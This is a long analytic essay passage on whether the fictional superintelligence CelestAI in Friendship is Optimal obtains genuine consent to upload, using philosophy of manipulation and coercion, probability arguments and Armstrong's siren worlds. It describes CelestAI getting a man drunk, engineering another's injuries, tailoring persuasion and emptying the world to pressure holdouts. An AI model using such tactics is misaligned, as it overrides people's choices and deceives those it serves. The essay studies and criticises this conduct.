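People also may not have a fully fixed set of values for CelestAI to know. *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI*, a LessWrong story whose author saw *Friendship is Optimal* as a utopia, comes with a warning that almost nobody has complete and consistent preferences. A woman may want to stay near her elderly father and also want to be free of her arthritis, without ever having decided which matters more. She may decide to upload if CelestAI talks about her arthritis, and decide against it if CelestAI talks about her father. Neither conversation would misrepresent her values, and she might sincerely endorse either decision. So a persuader could often choose a person's answer without going against anything that person valued.

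### Death as the alternative

Chatoyance's own reason for emigrating is that she would otherwise die. She calls uploading a sure bet, compared with the faint hope that religion is more than a way of escaping the horror of death. Many of the first emigrants were terminally ill, and the argument is strongest for them. A patient may also have to choose between an operation and death, and we don't usually say that his illness forced him to agree, at least when the surgeon didn't help cause it. The comparison therefore doesn't cover Greg, who was bleeding to death from an explosion that CelestAI could have spared him.

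The argument that people die if they don't upload is weaker for a healthy person of thirty. CelestAI's offer stays open until he dies, so he loses little by waiting a few decades, apart from the risk of a sudden accident. The argument gives him a reason to agree eventually, but it gives CelestAI's defenders no reason to think he was right to agree when he did.

Some readers also deny that people escape death by uploading. One of them told Chatoyance that the person who sits in the chair is destroyed and an exact duplicate wakes up in Equestria, which he called "the ultimate bait and switch". He would be happy to know that a pony copy of him was enjoying itself somewhere, as parents are happy for their children, but he didn't want to die for it.

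Chatoyance answered that people are patterns of information, and compared them to a song: if you have two identical copies and delete one, you still have the song. She thinks that anyone who feels otherwise must still believe, deep down, in a soul. Another commenter, with a background in computer science, suggested that consciousness may shut down each night and start afresh in the morning, in which case uploading would be no different from going to sleep and waking up.

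Chatoyance is too quick to attribute all the resistance to religion. Eric Olson, for instance, argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism. On that view, someone whose body CelestAI has frozen and shattered into powder is dead, whether or not souls exist. Chatoyance admits that she sees both sides. Her fallback argument is that if souls exist and can attach to a body, they can presumably attach to a simulation too.

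One could treat the question as a bet, as she does. Suppose a man expects forty more years of life, and that uploading will give him a thousand if the upload is really him and nothing if it is only a copy. If he cares only about the expected number of years, he should upload as long as he thinks there is more than a 4 percent chance that it will be him. Chatoyance has in mind much longer lives, of vigintillions of years (a vigintillion is a one followed by 63 zeros). The chance he needs is then smaller than the chance of picking one particular atom at random from the Earth. By this reasoning, which most people would doubt before they acted on it, he should upload even if he is almost certain that it will kill him.

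For consent, who is right about the copy problem matters less than whether the person knew about it. Someone who has thought about the problem and decides to upload anyway has agreed to the risk. Someone who believes that uploading is death might even agree to die so that a happy successor can exist, which would be an unusual but intelligible choice. But a man who assumes he will wake up somewhere nicer, because nobody raised the possibility that he might not, hasn't agreed to everything CelestAI is about to do.

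### A valid yes and a good outcome

Readers who defend CelestAI often point to how good life in Equestria is. Chatoyance says that no meaningful evil can exist there and that every event adds to the satisfaction of somebody's values. She calls the story a special form of horror because the outcome is "completely desirable". Her one complaint is that most Optimalverse stories end soon after the upload because there is no drama left to write about. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay that calls the story quasi-utopian, describes how CelestAI makes each emigrant a circle of friends who are full people, which spares emigrants from constantly having to compare themselves with her.

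Good outcomes in Equestria may be reasons to want to live there, but they have no bearing on whether Lars agreed to go. A surgeon who removes a tumour from a sleeping patient without asking may save the patient's life and still wrong him. A climber who sets out on a dangerous route after hearing all the warnings has consented to the risk, even if he dies on the way up. The emigrants' gratitude is also evidence about outcomes, and CelestAI helped produce it.

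The Eldraeverse post judges the outcome separately from the consent. It calls humanity in the story "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky", because most people carry on as recognisable versions of themselves and have their values satisfied, when most attempts to build a god would have gone far worse. It says that the Transcend, the godlike AI in its own setting, would gladly give people friendship and ponies if that suited them, but that it should do so with "rather tighter consent rules".

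## The view that the agreement means nothing

Tighter consent rules would not satisfy readers who think that nobody can give CelestAI meaningful consent, because she could have got almost anyone to agree. TV Tropes records an exchange that illustrates their worry. Lars learns that CelestAI could have spared him his miserable first month as a pony by changing his brain, but that he would have refused at the start. He asks why she didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change. She stares at him until he realises that she did.

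Lars asked for the change sincerely, and by then he had good reason to want it. His request still doesn't show whether the change suited him, because CelestAI would presumably have kept arranging things until he asked. Steven_Bukal comes close to this view in remarking that people leave a talk with a superintelligence in the state of mind it wanted. The LessWrong user kap goes further in *kap's Shortform*, suggesting that an AI might predict people so well that, even when it honestly tries to inform them and leave the decision to them, "it can't help but choose your decision". If so, Lars's request would not show whether the change suited him even if CelestAI had been candid with him.

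### How much a yes reveals

Suppose you know nothing about a stranger except that uploading is as likely to be good for her as bad, so the probability that it is good is 0.5. An ordinary adviser talks to her. He wins a yes from 80 percent of the people uploading would benefit and from 20 percent of those it would harm. If she says yes to him, the probability that uploading is good for her rises to

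(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

CelestAI gets a yes from 99 percent of the people who would benefit from uploading and 98 percent of those it would harm. The same calculation gives 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.49), or about 0.503, as the probability that uploading would benefit a stranger who says yes. That probability was 0.5 before she answered.

Only the ratio between the two success rates affects how strongly a person's agreement indicates that they would benefit. The adviser is four times as likely to persuade someone who would benefit as someone who wouldn't, whereas for CelestAI the ratio is about 1.01. A worse adviser who persuaded only 8 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second would have the same ratio, so agreement with him would be equally strong evidence.

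The table applies these rates to a thousand people, half of whom would benefit from uploading and half of whom would suffer. It includes Prime Intellect, which asks nobody, for comparison.

| Who does the asking | People who upload and benefit | People who upload and suffer | Chance that uploading is good for someone who uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adviser | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| CelestAI | 495 | 490 | 0.503 |
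| Nobody (Prime Intellect) | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |

Compared with no rule, CelestAI's consent rule spares ten of the five hundred people whom uploading would harm, but it also keeps out five who would have been better off. The fifteen refusals are more informative than the agreements, since ten of the fifteen people are right to refuse.

Persistence has the same effect as skill. If the ordinary adviser asks up to twenty times, with the same chance of success each time, he gets a yes from practically everyone who would benefit and from 1 − 0.8^20, or about 98.8 percent, of those who would suffer. The probability that someone who agrees would benefit drops back to 0.503. Real people who have said no several times tend to become harder to persuade, so the drop would be slower in practice.

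The argument depends heavily on the figure of 98 percent, and Iceman simply stipulates something like it. But a superintelligence could plausibly get near that figure by persuading people in small steps. A man who would never agree to upload might agree to try a game, then to spend his evenings on it, then to visit a centre for an hour. CelestAI would have nowhere to start with someone whose values never conflicted, but hardly anyone is like that.

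kap also worries about what happens to the standard itself. An AI that gradually changes what people value can satisfy their values the whole time, because the standard moves with them. A yes from someone CelestAI had changed like this might be excellent evidence that uploading is good for the person he has become, and no evidence that it was good for him as he was when she started.

### Deciding whether to listen

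If almost everyone who hears CelestAI out ends up agreeing, the decision that matters comes earlier, when a person chooses whether to hear her out. Let p be the probability that uploading is good for you, G what you gain if it is, and L what you lose if it isn't. Treat listening as certain to end in a yes. Then listening pays only if

pG > (1 − p)L.

Suppose you are 90 percent sure that uploading would be good for you, and that the gain is worth 10 and the loss 100. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so you shouldn't listen unless you are more than about 91 percent sure.

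The same person should listen to the ordinary adviser. His expected gain is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, and his expected loss is only 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, because the adviser would usually fail to talk him into a mistake. Listening would still be worthwhile if he were only 72 percent sure that uploading would be good for him.

By this calculation, she should refuse to listen to CelestAI only if the possible loss is large. A woman with a month to live has little to lose, unless she fears that Equestria might be worse than death. If she stands to gain 10 and lose 1, she should listen as long as she thinks uploading has more than about a 9 percent chance of being good for her.

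In the story, hardly anyone makes this decision knowingly. People buy a PonyPad to play a game. According to TV Tropes, many players don't realise at first that CelestAI runs all the other ponies they meet, and she begins urging players to emigrate before the practice is widespread. A player like Síofra has already listened to CelestAI for many evenings by the time she asks whether she can trust her. People who avoid the game still have friends and relatives who play it, and CelestAI can choose what to tell those players.

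### Refusing everything

The practical answer is to refuse whatever CelestAI proposes, which is the advice in the title of Defoloce's story about Greg, *Always Say No*. Someone has to decide on this before he hears any arguments, and refuse even when the arguments are good. If he resolves to refuse unless he hears a really convincing argument, he has no protection, because CelestAI's arguments will be convincing.

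People sometimes have good reason to disregard arguments they find convincing, though doing so sounds irrational. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) how he used to read crackpot books about ancient history. Each one convinced him, and then the rebuttals convinced him just as thoroughly. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad on such subjects, so he ignored them and accepted what most experts believed. Someone facing CelestAI has no comparable experts to rely on, and after a few decades most of the people they might have asked have uploaded as ponies.

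The policy also has serious drawbacks. With the figures above, a refuser gives up an expected gain of 9 to avoid an expected loss of 10, so he comes out only slightly ahead. If he were 95 percent sure that uploading would be good for him, he would give up an expected gain of 9.5 to avoid an expected loss of 5. He also has to ignore true warnings, as many of the fleshers in *Diaspora* did.

He has to keep refusing for life, since the only other way to avoid uploading that TV Tropes lists is suicide. For him to have even a 50 percent chance of refusing for forty years, his chance of agreeing on any given day can be no higher than about one in 21,000.

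### Living at CelestAI's mercy

A person who manages to refuse for forty years spends those years at CelestAI's mercy. According to the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom, being at her mercy is enough to make that person unfree, however kindly she treats them.

Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom means not being dominated. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests and opinions, even if he never interferes. A slave with a kind master may do what he likes all his life, but only because his master lets him, and he has to worry about keeping his master in a good mood. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including rigging the consequences of people's choices. CelestAI does this to Greg when she cancels his missions, although she hasn't coerced him under the definition in her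 programming.

Emigrants depend on CelestAI even more. According to TV Tropes, she lets some of them die if they ask, but only when she is convinced that it would satisfy their values. A pony who wants to die must therefore persuade CelestAI, who is much harder to persuade than he was when he agreed to emigrate.

CelestAI's defenders can answer that a master's mood may change, whereas CelestAI cannot decide to stop satisfying human values, because Hanna built her to do so. Pettit accepts that power need not dominate people if its holder is forced to follow their interests and ideas. But he thinks people must also be able to contest how the power is used, and that consenting to it once is no substitute, since someone who agrees to become a slave is still a slave. Nobody can effectively contest what CelestAI does. Steven_Bukal noted that by the time you notice a superintelligence doing things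 that make you want to stop it, you are probably far too late.

*Varieties of Doom* raises a different worry: that people living beside a benevolent superior being would wallow in their own inferiority. CelestAI's made-to-order friends may spare emigrants that, but they don't reduce her power, because she designs them.

Domination is a good reason not to build CelestAI, but it is less clear that it voids any particular agreement. Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), objected to Pettit that a large enough group of citizens could always unite to dominate the rest, so nobody is ever free by Pettit's standard. If Simpson is right, domination alone can't invalidate consent, or nobody's consent would ever count. Even the slave can give some permissions. A friend who wants to borrow his coat ought to ask him, and does nothing wrong by taking it if he says yes, though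 his permission counts for much less when his master is the one asking.

### Siren worlds

Inspecting CelestAI's offer very carefully before agreeing to it may not avoid the problem, for reasons that Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, explained in 2014.

Armstrong imagined a confined, evil superintelligence that can only design possible futures and show them to human inspectors, along with a plan for achieving each one. It has to do this honestly, and any future the inspectors approve will happen. The AI therefore designs what Armstrong called a siren world, an irresistibly attractive future that contains terrible suffering where the inspectors won't find it. It can probably do this because a whole future is far more complicated than any checks people could run on it.

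Armstrong then removes the AI from the example. Siren worlds are among the possible futures whether or not anybody designs them, so people who searched every possible future for the best-looking one could end up choosing a siren world. They might also choose a marketing world, his name for a future that seems as good as possible but hides no deliberate evil. To show why a truly good future would lose to a marketing world, he imagines two superintelligences trying to impress an outside observer. One has happy people whom it leaves to live as they like, and the other has puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything. The puppets will get the higher score, since happy people don't spend all their time showing observers that they are happy.

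Under the consent rule, CelestAI succeeds when a person says yes, and it chooses what to say and show them to get that answer. kap imagines every possible text and its effect on readers, and calls the ability to choose the most influential one an extreme superpower.

Although CelestAI really does want emigrants to be satisfied, Equestria is somewhat like a siren world, because each emigrant sees only the private world she has made for him. TV Tropes points out, as Iceman himself has, that she would satisfy a serial killer's values by designing ponies to be his victims. Emigrants don't see the alien civilisations she destroys, and if one worried about what was happening outside, she could show him a comforting illusion. By the end of the story, one of the things Hanna values most is not having made a terrible mistake, and CelestAI can satisfy that value too.

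The LessWrong user damiensnyder, in *damiensnyder's Shortform*, at first gave little credence to siren worlds, thinking that the best-looking world was more likely to be good than bad. Then damiensnyder read a comment proposing a test: find the image that most strongly triggers a cat-recognition program, and see whether it looks like a cat. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran a similar test in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). They searched for images that image-recognition networks would label with high confidence, and found patterns that people couldn't recognise. One network was over 99 percent confident that some static was a lion.

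This makes it harder to assume that whatever a judge likes best will probably be good. It doesn't prove that a superintelligence could find an equivalent of the static that works on humans, because people differ from image classifiers and can take their time and ask questions.

Armstrong's remedy is to search less thoroughly, for example by picking at random from all the futures that seem acceptable. Suppose one future in 10^100 is decent and one in 10^120 is a siren world. People who looked at 10^110 random futures would find about ten billion decent ones, with only about a one in ten billion chance of finding a siren world. Someone talking to CelestAI can't use this remedy, because she does the searching and tells him only the option she selects.

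### Whom CelestAI asks, and how hard she has to try

In the probability argument, CelestAI tries to win over everybody. If she approached only people who would benefit, a yes would again be good evidence that uploading is good for the person. Suppose she judges correctly for 95 percent of people whether uploading would be good for them, and speaks only to those she thinks it would help. Then uploading is good for about 95 percent of the people who say yes, but the same was true of everyone she spoke to before any of them answered. The reply therefore tells an onlooker almost nothing beyond what her decision to ask already showed. People are relying on her judgment and restraint to protect them, much as they would if she never asked.

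CelestAI's defenders may say that everyone would benefit from uploading, so she approaches only people who would benefit. Someone who trusts the goal Hanna gave her should start with a probability well above 0.5 that a given person would benefit. But then the argument for uploading rests on that goal, and it applies just as well to people who say no.

Another reply is that some agreements take CelestAI far more effort to win than others. Suppose she begins with a plain announcement, and 60 percent of the people who would benefit from uploading sign up at once, along with 10 percent of those it would harm. Uploading is good for about 86 percent of these early emigrants. She then works on everyone else until she reaches her usual totals of 99 percent of the first group and 98 percent of the second. Uploading is good for about 31 percent of the people who agree only at this later stage. An agreement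 that took her years to win would then be evidence that the person should have stayed on Earth. An early agreement would be better evidence in favor of uploading than the ordinary adviser could provide, as long as CelestAI hadn't tailored the announcement.

A strict version of the view would also forbid CelestAI from uploading anyone, because no yes to her would count. That includes the dying woman who asks on the first day the centres open and would have asked no matter who ran them. It is hard to believe that respecting this woman means leaving her to die.

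### Poor evidence and real authority

People who see consent as an exercise of authority can accept the probability argument and still say that a yes to CelestAI counts as consent. David Owens argues in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) that we have an interest in controlling what others may do to us, whether or not we use that control well. On this view, Lars's permission matters because he had the authority to give it.

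In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes several reasons for wanting a choice. One is that we often know best what we will like, as when we order dinner. Another is that we want some things to reflect our own taste. Scanlon wants to choose the pictures for his walls, even if an expert would choose better ones. A third is that it can be demeaning to lose a choice that other adults have. The probability argument undermines only the first reason. A man who knows that he will choose badly in CelestAI's company may still want the choice to be his.

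The agreement may still not be Lars's own. Suppose a decorator has already bought some pictures, and steers Scanlon around the gallery so deftly that he picks the same ones. He chose them, but they reflect her taste. Or suppose a weak king signs whatever his chief minister puts in front of him. His decrees are valid and his subjects have to obey them, but historians would say that the minister ruled. If one of the decrees gave the minister a large estate, few people would think that the king's signature justified the minister in keeping it. Similarly, Lars's agreement with CelestAI may give his friends a reason not to drag him out of the centre without excusing what she did to get it.

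People could in principle test how much a yes to CelestAI reveals about what someone wanted beforehand. Somebody else would have to explain uploading to a large number of people before she had spoken to any of them, and secretly record who wanted it. CelestAI would then talk to them all. A yes to her would reveal almost nothing about people's earlier wishes if she converted nearly everyone who had said no, and a good deal if most of them still refused. Nobody in the stories runs this test, and once *Equestria Online* is on sale, people she hasn't already influenced become harder to find.

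A thought experiment helps with the question of authority, though no real experiment would settle it. In it, CelestAI is certain that Lars will agree on Thursday, but uploads him on Wednesday while he is asleep. Anyone who thinks she wrongs him by not waiting must accept that his agreement would have meant something, but a person who sees no difference between the two days can still hold that it means nothing.

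## The view that it depends on the means used

Most people would want to treat Lars differently from the dying woman who asks to upload on the first day. CelestAI got Lars drunk to get his agreement, but did nothing to get the woman's. Readers who take a middle position can say that the woman consented and Lars didn't. They accept that CelestAI could have got a yes from almost anyone, but they judge each agreement by what she actually did to get it. Similarly, a locksmith who could open most of the doors on his street hasn't broken in when a neighbour invites him in for dinner.

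Alistair Young, who writes the Eldraeverse stories, leans toward this view when he asks for "rather tighter consent rules" in his Eldraeverse post, though he doesn't spell them out. He also wants ethical constraints, and he is horrified that CelestAI creates minds to serve other people's values without first checking whether those values are sane or decent. CelestAI could probably get around any rule about the state of the person who agrees, so limits on her own actions would restrict her more. To write those limits, a designer would have to know which kinds of influence spoil consent, and philosophers have mostly studied two, manipulation and coercion.

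### What manipulation is

Robert Noggle reviews the main accounts of manipulation in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His running example is Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. Irving might then charm her, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk. Most people would call each of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

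If manipulation means bypassing a person's reasoning, a hidden message in a film that made people want cola would count, provided such messages worked as well as people imagine. On a strict reading, Irving's nagging and flattery would not count, because Tonya goes on thinking throughout. But counting every influence that isn't a reason would include too much. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may teach smokers nothing new, and a man who wears a suit to an interview gives no evidence of how he dresses on other days, but neither is obviously manipulation. CelestAI's appearance is a bit like the suit. According to TV Tropes, people would find her very difficult to deal with if she didn't look like Princess Celestia, and she occasionally reminds them that she doesn't think like a pony or a human.

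Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Their account fits a surgeon who mentions a 90 percent survival rate because patients are less likely to agree if they hear about a 10 percent death rate. It also fits the badges and points in *Equestria Online*, which TV Tropes' contributors think are there to steer players who like to see numbers go up. It doesn't fit a teenager who nags her parents for a phone or a mother who makes her son feel guilty about Christmas, because neither hides anything. Lars tells CelestAI that she is coercing people, and she keeps trying to influence him.

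In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't fit the situation. The manipulator can also make someone dwell on something that matters less. For example, Shakespeare's Iago makes Othello believe wrongly that his wife is unfaithful, brood over a handkerchief and become murderously jealous.

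Philosophers who favor this account disagree about whose standards to use. Suppose CelestAI believes the dating statistics she gives David, but they are false. If the facts set the standard, she has manipulated him by giving him a false belief. Noggle held that it depends on whether she thinks she is leading him astray, and here she doesn't. Anne Barnhill's version also requires the lapse to be of a kind that is usually, or in the circumstances probably, bad for the person. By that test, much of what CelestAI does would not be manipulation if Equestria is as good for David as she thinks. None of these versions covers Irving's threat to sulk, because he tricks nobody if he really would do it.

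In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a case similar to the sulking. A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. She has neither persuaded nor forced him. Influences of this kind lie on a scale between persuasion, which puts no pressure on people, and coercion, which puts a great deal on them.

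Iago puts no pressure on Othello, so pressure can't explain every case of manipulation either. Some philosophers define manipulation as "trickery or pressure", which covers the cases but doesn't explain why we use one word for both. In 2025 Noggle suggested that a manipulator always gets people to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets them to act against their better judgment. But not everyone who gives in to pressure is making a mistake. Tonya may sensibly decide that staying friends with Irving matters more than her plans for the evening.

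Michael Klenk looks at the manipulator's attitude instead. He argued in 2022 that manipulators are careless in that they choose how to influence someone without regard to whether the method shows that person a reason to do what they want. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk accepts that the trickery account explains many standard cases, but thinks it fails in the cases that matter most. On his own account, a manipulator needn't intend to mislead anyone. A program that tests thousands of screen layouts and keeps whichever sells the most has no such intention, but it may well settle on layouts that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

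Plenty of harmless people are careless in Klenk's sense. A host who puts on music to get his guests to dance doesn't care whether it gives them a reason to. Still, Klenk's account describes CelestAI well. She tries money, argument and finally alcohol on Lars, and seems to care only about which one works.

Moti Gorin argues that people can manipulate others even by giving them good reasons. In one of his examples, a man wants an acquaintance dead and knows that the acquaintance would see no point in living if God did not exist, so he gives him sound arguments that God does not exist. The acquaintance may follow every step, but most people would still think that the man had manipulated him. In another example, a politician named Jones mentions the Bible so that religious voters will think he is like them. His plan depends on their reasoning properly and drawing the obvious conclusion. Gorin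 thinks manipulators deliberately use a kind of influence that doesn't track reasons, even if it works through the other person's reasoning.

Some writers now doubt that anyone will find a definition to cover all this, including Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped popularise the idea of nudging people towards better choices. In *Manipulation* (2025) he still proposes a legal right against manipulation, because he thinks lawmakers need only a rough definition of the forms worth regulating. A reader deciding whether Lars consented can also work with a rough definition, but needs to know how much manipulation invalidates an agreement.

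### How much manipulation spoils consent

A woman who agrees to a second date partly because the man wore his one good shirt has still agreed. Faden and Beauchamp require only that consent be substantially free of other people's control, so mild manipulation doesn't void it. A patient who takes a drug to avoid a frown from his doctor might be near the limit of what this standard allows.

If we measure control by how few people can resist, CelestAI's best arguments count as about as controlling as a gun. But nobody thinks a mathematician controls her readers because her proof convinces all of them. Faden and Beauchamp avoid this problem by treating persuasion as non-controlling however well it works, since the listener accepts the reasons as his own. We can usually tell whether an ordinary doctor is persuading or manipulating her patients by whether they sometimes refuse. CelestAI's listeners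 almost never refuse in either case, so we have to look at what she does to win their consent.

Sophie Gibert, in a 2023 paper, says that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, and not because of anything it does to a person's thinking. She would therefore look for a right that CelestAI has infringed. This works well for Lars, who has a right not to have alcohol put in his blood without being asked. It helps less when someone works on a lonely man's feelings without lying to him or touching him, unless we invent a right for the purpose.

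The fact that CelestAI would have won Lars over fairly in another month doesn't make his agreement valid, just as a burglar can't excuse taking your old television by showing that you would have given it to him if he had asked. Her good intentions don't make it valid either. Noggle describes a version of Irving who manipulates Tonya so that she won't go back to an abusive partner. Many people would approve, on balance, and still wish that he had found another way. Massimo Renzo's explanation, in a 2025 paper, is that Irving has adopted Tonya's happiness as his goal but hasn't left her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

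### Threats, offers and baselines

CelestAI doesn't drag anyone into the chair, so if she coerces people, she must do it through the choices she gives them. Kiener's Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Coercion* traces most of the modern debate about coercion to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. A robber threatens to make you worse off if you refuse, whereas an employer offers to make you better off if you accept. Many philosophers after Nozick assumed that only threats can coerce.

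Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what "worse off" is measured against, which Nozick called the baseline. He considered both what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave, because he ought not to beat the man at all. Nozick thought that when the two baselines give different answers, we should use the one the recipient prefers, so the owner is threatening his slave.

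The example matters here because CelestAI controls so much of what normally happens. If the baseline were always the normal course of events, she could turn any threat into an offer by first carrying it out every day for a while.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful and leaves that person no reasonable alternative. A boss coerces an employee if he threatens to fire her unless she sleeps with him, but not if he threatens to fire her unless she does her work. This definition explains why coercion invalidates consent, but we can't apply it until we know what people have a right to. It also implies, oddly, that a police officer who legitimately threatens to shoot a gunman unless he drops his weapon doesn't coerce him.

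According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought several baselines were useful and that the choice between them depends on what the dispute is about. Kiener makes a similar point about consent. A threat to break someone's windows is wrongful, but it may not void a contract he signs because of it, since he could have found another way out or claimed the cost of the glass afterwards.

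Other philosophers think offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman argued in 1981 that an offer is coercive if the person making it actively keeps you from something better. An employer might offer you a badly paid job while stopping you from looking for work elsewhere. Joel Feinberg thought an offer could be coercive even without this condition. He described a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother sleeps with him. The millionaire didn't make the child ill, but Feinberg thought his offer coerced the mother because refusing it was unbearable.

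### Lars's complaint

Lars complains that emptying the world forces people into Equestria. CelestAI replies that this isn't coercion as Hanna's program defines it. We don't know the definition's wording, but it would support her reply if it counted only threats as coercion and judged them against the normal course of events. If Lars refuses, he will go on living in an emptying world, as he would have if she had never asked.

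This baseline leaves out what Lars loses when other people upload. Suppose he values life on Earth at 100 when everybody is there and life in Equestria at 60, and that life on Earth loses a point for every 1 percent of people who leave. Until 40 percent have gone, he should stay. When half have gone, life on Earth is worth 50 to him. CelestAI can then truthfully tell him that he will gain 10 by uploading, although she hasn't improved her offer and he will be 40 worse off than if nobody had left.

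Harry Frankfurt, whose story about Black and Jones helped CelestAI's defenders earlier, would use a different baseline because he thought the normal course of events was too unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt compares a proposal with what would happen if the person making it were absent. Without CelestAI, Lars has a busy world to spend his money in, which supports his complaint. But the comparison depends on when we remove her. If she vanishes on the afternoon they talk, Lars is still rich in a half-empty world, and her proposal looks like an offer again.

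On Wertheimer's account, Lars has to show that CelestAI wronged him, which is hard as long as people leave because they want to. Nobody owes Lars a working restaurant or a crowded city, and if his favourite chef retires to the seaside, she hasn't wronged him. He also helped set up the emigration business and got rich from it.

A landlord who wants a building to himself is a closer comparison. He pays each tenant a fair price to leave until only one is left, on the sixth floor. She can't complain that her neighbours accepted his money. But suppose he then lets the lift break down and makes her another offer. She has a right to a working lift, and if she can't manage the stairs, she has no reasonable alternative to accepting. By Wertheimer's test he has coerced her, though he never threatened her.

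CelestAI never agreed to keep human society running, so it isn't obvious that she owes anyone the services they lost when the engineers and nurses left. The best argument that she does is that she persuaded those workers to leave, knowing who depended on them. Someone who takes away help that others rely on may have to replace it, particularly if, like CelestAI, they could do so easily. Her defenders might reply that the engineers had every right to stop working, and that she only told them about a better life. That reply is weaker if she got the engineers to agree the same way she got Lars to. So the strength of Lars's complaint depends partly on whether other people's agreements were valid.

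Even if they all were, part of the complaint remains. Imagine a town of a hundred people. One of them is dying and uploads. The other ninety-nine would rather live in the full town than in Equestria, but one of them would leave once one person had gone, another once two had gone, and so on, until everyone has left. Ninety-nine people end up with a life they like less than the one they had, although each of them made a sensible decision and nobody threatened or deceived them.

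The townspeople didn't plan this, but CelestAI would have seen it coming and made use of it. Scott Anderson thinks philosophers should pay more attention to people in her position. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he points out that most accounts since Nozick explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes. On his own account, as Kiener describes it, one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to limit or alter what the other can do. Lars would easily count as coerced on that definition, and so would the last man on Earth, who never agreed to anything but had to live in what was left. However, Anderson's definition doesn't determine which agreements are void, and Kiener notes that philosophers who leave morality out of their definitions of coercion often admit this.

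A lawyer for Lars could argue that the empty world doesn't void his agreement, but does mean that CelestAI shouldn't get credit for how attractive her offer had become.

### Deadlines she made and deadlines she found

Some people agree to upload under a deadline that CelestAI did not cause, such as a terminal illness, just as Yatima and Inoshiro did not cause the stars to collide in *Diaspora*. These people can still consent to the only rescue available, as a patient can consent to an operation they would die without.

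A man drowning at sea would welcome a rope from anyone, but whether his promise to pay for it binds him depends on who is holding it. He probably owes a modest fee to a passing sailor who asks for one, but he owes nothing to a sailor who pushed him in. Wertheimer's own example is a lifeguard who demands a large payment before he will rescue a swimmer. The lifeguard didn't cause the danger, and the swimmer is better off paying than drowning, but he had a duty to rescue her for free.

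CelestAI resembles the passing sailor at some times and the lifeguard at others. She is like the sailor to the dying woman on the first day, provided that uploading is the only way to save the woman. She may be more like the lifeguard to the sick man she leaves untreated, depending on whether she has a duty to treat him. As she learns more medicine, more patients are in his position, because she could cure them without uploading them. An agreement that would have been valid in the first year might therefore be void ten years later, even though the patient is just as ill and says the same words.

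In her dealings with Greg, CelestAI is close to the sailor who pushed. As far as we know, she didn't set off the explosion, but she could have spared him, and she wanted him to be hurt badly enough to upload. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, compares people who bluff about harm they will do with people who falsely warn of harm from another source. He thinks the bluffers probably commit a different and worse wrong. Yatima and Inoshiro would have been lying if they had invented the collision, but if they had pretended that they would burn the Earth themselves, they would also have been using the fleshers' fear of them. CelestAI's warnings to Greg were true, but she could have removed the danger, so they were also partly threats.

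### The methods, one at a time

The table applies four accounts of manipulation to CelestAI's methods, and its last column gives the verdict that seems most reasonable on the middle view.

| Method | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? | Careless about reasons? | Is the yes valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired judgment | Yes, if she causes it secretly | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No, if the person can't think clearly |
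| Selective truth | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the missing fact would have changed the answer |
| Made-to-order companionship | Only if the person doesn't know who made the companion | Disputed | A little | Yes | Only if the person knows |
| Changed circumstances | Often | No, if the changes are real | Yes | Disputed | Not if she wronged the person by making the change |
| Patience | No | No | Yes | Usually | Yes, unless the person agrees only to make her stop |
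| Tailored argument | Partly | No, if it is true and relevant | No | Yes | Usually, though this is the most disputed case |

The accounts agree that drink undermines Lars's consent. He doesn't know how much alcohol is in his blood, and it impairs his judgment without giving him anything relevant to uploading to consider. Even if he had got himself drunk, CelestAI should have waited until the next morning. Being near death is different because a wounded man may be lucid, and surgeons accept consent from such patients every day. Greg's agreement is doubtful mainly because of how he came to be bleeding. Red Pearl's is doubtful for the same reason, and because CelestAI and Greg were secretly working together when they talked her into going.

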